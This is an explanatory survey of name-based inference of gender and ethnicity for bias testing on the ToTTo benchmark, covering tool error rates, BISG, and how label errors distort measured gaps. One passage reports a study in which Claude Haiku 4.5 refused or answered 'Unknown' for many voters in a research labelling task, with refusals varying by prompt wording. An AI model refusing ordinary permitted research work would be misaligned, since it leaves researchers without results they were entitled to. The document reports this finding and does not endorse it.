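A tool that labels people by their names starts from a list of people whose gender or ethnicity is on record. If 77% of the people called Leslie on the list are women, the tool labels every new Leslie a woman. It will mislabel 23% of them, and possibly more if the new Leslies come from another country or generation.

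Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, measured such errors by comparing the output of four gender tools and four ethnicity tools with how 19,924 scholars described themselves in a survey. The scholars had published in sociology, economics or communication journals.

The most popular tool for inferring gender from names, genderize.io, was wrong for only 4.6% of respondents, but it was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It misgendered 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. Writing Chinese names in the Latin alphabet removes information about gender. For example, the masculine name 张伟 and the feminine name 张薇 both become "Zhang Wei". The tools have no label for non-binary people and were wrong about all of them, so names can't help to enlarge ToTTo's group of seven people outside the two gender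 groups.

The most accurate ethnicity tool was wrong for 14% of respondents, even though Lockhart and colleagues counted partly correct answers as correct. It was wrong for less than 10% of white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars, but for 55% to 80% of those who were Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, or who chose "other". Because of slavery, Black and white Americans share many names, so even a better algorithm could not fully separate them by name.

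An address can help. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a standard method in the United States, combines census figures for surnames and places:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that one in 100,000 white Americans and five in 100,000 Black Americans live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying the surname share by the neighbourhood rate for each group gives a white-to-Black ratio of 0.6 to 2.0, so a resident with this surname has a 77% chance of being Black. ToTTo's tables don't contain home addresses, and a birthplace such as "Chicago" is much less informative than a neighbourhood.

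Researchers also infer nationality from names. In *DIVINWD*, Saletti, Consonni and colleagues (2026) used Wikidata to study scientific authors and filled in missing genders and countries with genderize.io's software. They inferred 88% of the countries in their data from names. How well this works depends on the country. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* reports that NamSor, another tool, recognised most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names but did poorly on Nepalese and Tanzanian ones. Inferred labels would therefore be least reliable for some of the countries that ToTTo already covers thinly.

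### Language models and human annotators

Language models can also guess a person's ethnicity from a name. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested three of them against older tools on voters from North Carolina, one of the few US states whose voter file includes people's own answers about race. These are some of the results for 17,998 white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters:

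| Tool | Information used | Voters labelled | Correct among those labelled | Correct among labelled Black voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRU | Surname | 99.9% | 63.5% | 16.7% |
| WRU | Surname and address | 99.6% | 74.1% | 62.8% |
| pyethnicity | Full name | 100% | 78.5% | 64.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Full name and country | 50.5% | 89.3% | 67.2% |

WRU labelled 82% of Black voters as white when given only their surnames, so it would be a poor way to find more African Americans in ToTTo.

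Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025, looks the most accurate because it skipped the hard cases. It refused to answer for about 21% of voters and answered "Unknown" for most of the others it left unlabelled. It labelled only a quarter of the Black voters. On the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time and Haiku 89.3%.

The wording of the request also mattered. Haiku refused 99% of names under one wording, and adding the voter's county cut the share it labelled to 31%. Pipal and colleagues observe that requests resembling a query about an identifiable person draw more refusals. This could be a problem with ToTTo, where nearly every request would concern a public figure. However, a model could read a public figure's whole article instead of guessing from the name, an approach this test didn't cover.

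Human annotators can look up more than a name, but they too have to guess when a person hasn't stated their ethnicity. Pipal and colleagues had a research assistant consult public sources, such as university profiles, for 300 authors cited in political science journals. The assistant couldn't determine the race of 63. A second person independently coded 75 authors and agreed with the assistant on gender in 97.1% of cases, and on race in 86.7% of the cases where a judgment was possible. Agreement doesn't prove the labels correct, since two people looking at the same photograph can make the same mistake.

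Annotators can also work from labels already in Wikidata. *A Novel Method for Analysing Racial Bias* (Kocyigit, Andy and Wijaya, 2023) studies how American books portray Black and white people. It draws on the names and ethnicities, collected from Wikidata, of about 22,000 people who were born in, lived in or were citizens of the United States. Annotators could add missing labels to such a list, for example for white Americans. This would supply the comparison group that Wikidata mostly lacks, but the two groups' labels would come from different sources. If editors label famous Black Americans and annotators add less famous white Americans, fame would confound comparisons between the groups.

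### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a share a of the people labelled A really belong to group A, and a share b of those labelled B really belong to group B. Let μ_A and μ_B be the true average scores. If the errors are unrelated to the scores, the averages for the labelled groups are

Labelled A: a·μ_A + (1 − a)·μ_B

Labelled B: b·μ_B + (1 − b)·μ_A

Subtracting the second from the first gives

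Observed gap = (a + b − 1) × (μ_A − μ_B)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the observed gap is 0.7 times the true gap, so a true gap of 0.10 would appear as 0.07. Detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many examples (1/0.7² ≈ 2.04). A test on two groups of 128 with correct labels would therefore be more likely to detect the gap than a test on the same groups enlarged to 200 each using inferred labels, if the enlarged groups had these error rates.

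A tool's overall accuracy can't be used as a or b, the shares of each labeled group that are labeled correctly. If a tool is run on 100 Black people and 900 white people, and labels 70% of the Black people and 95% of the white people correctly, its accuracy is 92.5%. But it labels 115 people as Black, of whom only 70 are (61%), and 885 as white, of whom 855 are (97%). The observed gap between the groups is then only 57% of the true one. Labels for small groups are the least reliable, because even a low error rate in a large group can add many mislabeled people to a small one.

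Pipal and colleagues measured how much inferred labels shrink gaps between groups in real outcomes. In their sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters had registered as Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. With inferred labels, the gap ranged from 18.5 to 33.8 points, depending on the tool.

### When errors are related to scores

Labelling errors can also exaggerate a gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and the rest are in group B. A bank approves every loan in the rich neighbourhood and none in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points.

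An analyst who doesn't know people's groups might label everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. The approval rates then appear to be 100% and 0%. With a and b both 0.7, the formula for unrelated errors gives an observed gap of 16 points, not 100. The formula fails because everyone wrongly labelled A got a loan and no one wrongly labelled B did. In a second example, where the bank favours group B within each neighbourhood, a true gap of 10 points appears as 46.

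Labeling errors can reverse the gap between two groups' scores. Suppose a system averages 0.66 on tables about 100 men, 0.70 on tables about 80 women with English names and 0.40 on tables about 20 Chinese women. The average for all the women is 0.64, which is 0.02 below the men's. Suppose a name tool then labels half of the Chinese women as men, which is close to the error rate Lockhart and colleagues found for Chinese women, and makes no other errors. The averages become 0.67 for people labeled as women and 0.64 for people labeled as men, so the system appears to score 0.03 higher on tables about women.

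Dropping people with unclear names causes a similar problem. Pipal and colleagues found that white voters in their sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the gap was 10.3 years when measured with Haiku's labels. Most of the excess arose because Haiku often returned "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were unusually young.

One remedy is to replace single labels with probabilities. A table about someone called Leslie would count 0.77 towards the women's average and 0.23 towards the men's. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data and correct probabilities, this gives the correct gap between the averages if people with the same name have the same expected score whatever their group. This condition fails if the women called Leslie are mostly dancers and the men mostly footballers, and the system writes better about football. Both methods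 were tested on about 17 million US mortgage applications, with race inferred from the neighbourhood. Single labels overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting by probabilities understated them.

BIRDiE, a newer method, estimates group membership and outcomes together. Using probabilities based on surname and county, it estimated the gap in Democratic registration at 54.1 points, close to the true 52.9. It assumes that, among people of the same ethnicity in the same place, the outcome doesn't depend on the name. This assumption is plausible for party registration, but a data-to-text system receives the name as input, and the name may directly affect its output, as Ladhak and colleagues found when changed names led a model to invent nationalities. The method would need testing on examples with known labels before anyone relied on it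 for ToTTo.

### Adding sourced statements to Wikidata

Researchers can also find evidence of people's ethnicity and add it to Wikidata, where others can check and reuse it. Temple University describes a library project to represent artists of colour better. The project's team noticed that the vast majority of artists in Wikidata had no ethnicity label.

Shaik and colleagues tried to speed up this work with software. They took an existing catalogue of 112 Black scientists, which lists each person's name, dates, occupation and achievements, and used a program to find the matching Wikidata items. For each person and occupation, the program ranked five candidates. One of the researchers then checked the results:

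| Result | Persons | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct item ranked first | 93.75% | 59.17% |
| Correct item found but ranked lower | 4.47% | 35.00% |
| Correct item not found | 1.79% | 5.83% |

The program thus matched 105 of the 112 people correctly, or 93.75%. A bot that always added the ethnicity to the first candidate could have attached it to the wrong person in up to seven cases. Shaik and colleagues planned to use a bot and had begun to register one, but the trial added nothing to Wikidata. The 93.75% does not measure whether the catalogue describes people's ethnicity correctly. A bot would also still need sources that satisfy Wikidata's strict rule.

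Matching by name may have been unnecessary for many of these scientists, because the catalogue includes Wikipedia links that lead to their Wikidata items. ToTTo's links also lead to Wikidata items, so the main difficulty there is finding evidence for the labels rather than finding the item.

A catalogue of one minority enlarges that group but doesn't provide a comparison group, and a list of scientists would add few labels to a test set full of athletes. For ToTTo, a team could instead choose a few hundred people at random from the test set and search for sources on each of them, whatever their apparent ethnicity. Some people would remain unlabelled, but the choice of whose ethnicity to look up would no longer depend on editors' interests.

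### The dispute over labelling people

The main argument for adding labels is that disparities go unnoticed without them. Chen and colleagues note that US credit card and car loan companies must show that they don't discriminate by race, but generally can't require applicants to state it. Regulators have therefore inferred applicants' race, and labels from BISG supported a $98 million fine against a car loan company. Broad labels can hide disparities too. Lin, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling disaggregation of Asian American subgroups*, used the names of more than 300,000 people in Wikidata to help distinguish six groups, such as Filipino and Korean, that US statistics often combine as "Asian".

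Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that the error rate of name-based labels is unknowable without asking the people concerned, and that a rate from one population doesn't carry over to another. They say results without a comparison to self-reports "should not be taken seriously". Inferring gender from names also often misgenders trans people and erases non-binary people, and identifying members of a persecuted ethnic or religious group can put them in danger.

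Both sides largely agree that people's own descriptions are the best source. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* recommends self-identification for reasons of accuracy and ethics, but calls automated inference unavoidable in large historical studies, where asking everyone is impossible. ToTTo is small enough that a team could instead search by hand for self-descriptions, since many of its subjects are public figures who may have described themselves in interviews or memoirs.

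Lockhart and colleagues consider name-based labels suitable for studying how others perceive people, but not for studying identity. Such labels would therefore suit a test of whether a system writes worse sentences about people whose names readers associate with Black Americans. They would not justify calling those people "African Americans," because a name doesn't establish how someone identifies.

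Lockhart and colleagues also prefer averages over labels for individuals, and Saletti and colleagues followed this advice by using name-based labels only for aggregate estimates. To protect privacy, they also replaced identifiers with pseudonyms and removed names from their public data. They recommend stating what share of the labels is inferred and, where possible, repeating the analysis without the inferred labels. Pseudonyms wouldn't work for ToTTo, because anyone can look up the name in the original table. A public list of inferred ethnicities would therefore be a list of guesses about named people, many of them living. A team could publish the labels that have public sources and keep the inferred ones private, but this would make the full comparison harder to repeat.

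### Sampling more pages when building a test set

A team still building its test set can avoid much of this repair work by deliberately including more people from small groups, but few seem to do so. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, examined the papers behind 30 popular question-answering benchmarks and found only one that explicitly reported steps to address the representation of social groups.

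For a new version of ToTTo, a team could use Wikidata to list people by gender and citizenship, find the pages with suitable tables, and draw the same number from each group before annotators begin. The team could also balance topics, for example by choosing equal numbers of male and female sprinters from Kenya and Germany. This would avoid spending the annotation budget on examples that would later be discarded to match groups in the finished test set.

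When a test set doesn't reflect how common each group is, its plain average can mislead. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the people a system will describe but half of the test set, and the system scores 0.50 on this group and 0.70 on everyone else. The plain average is 0.60, but weighting each group by its real share gives 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.68. Pipal and colleagues drew 5,000 voters each from the white, Black and Hispanic groups, then checked their main results with this kind of weighting, matched to the whole voter file.

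Oversampling works well for gender and citizenship, which Wikidata records for many people. Ethnicity is harder, because a team can only sample people whose ethnicity it already knows. Sampling 1,000 people with a recorded ethnicity would produce large groups, but those groups would include only people editors had chosen to label. A team also can't sample pages or tables that are missing from Wikipedia.
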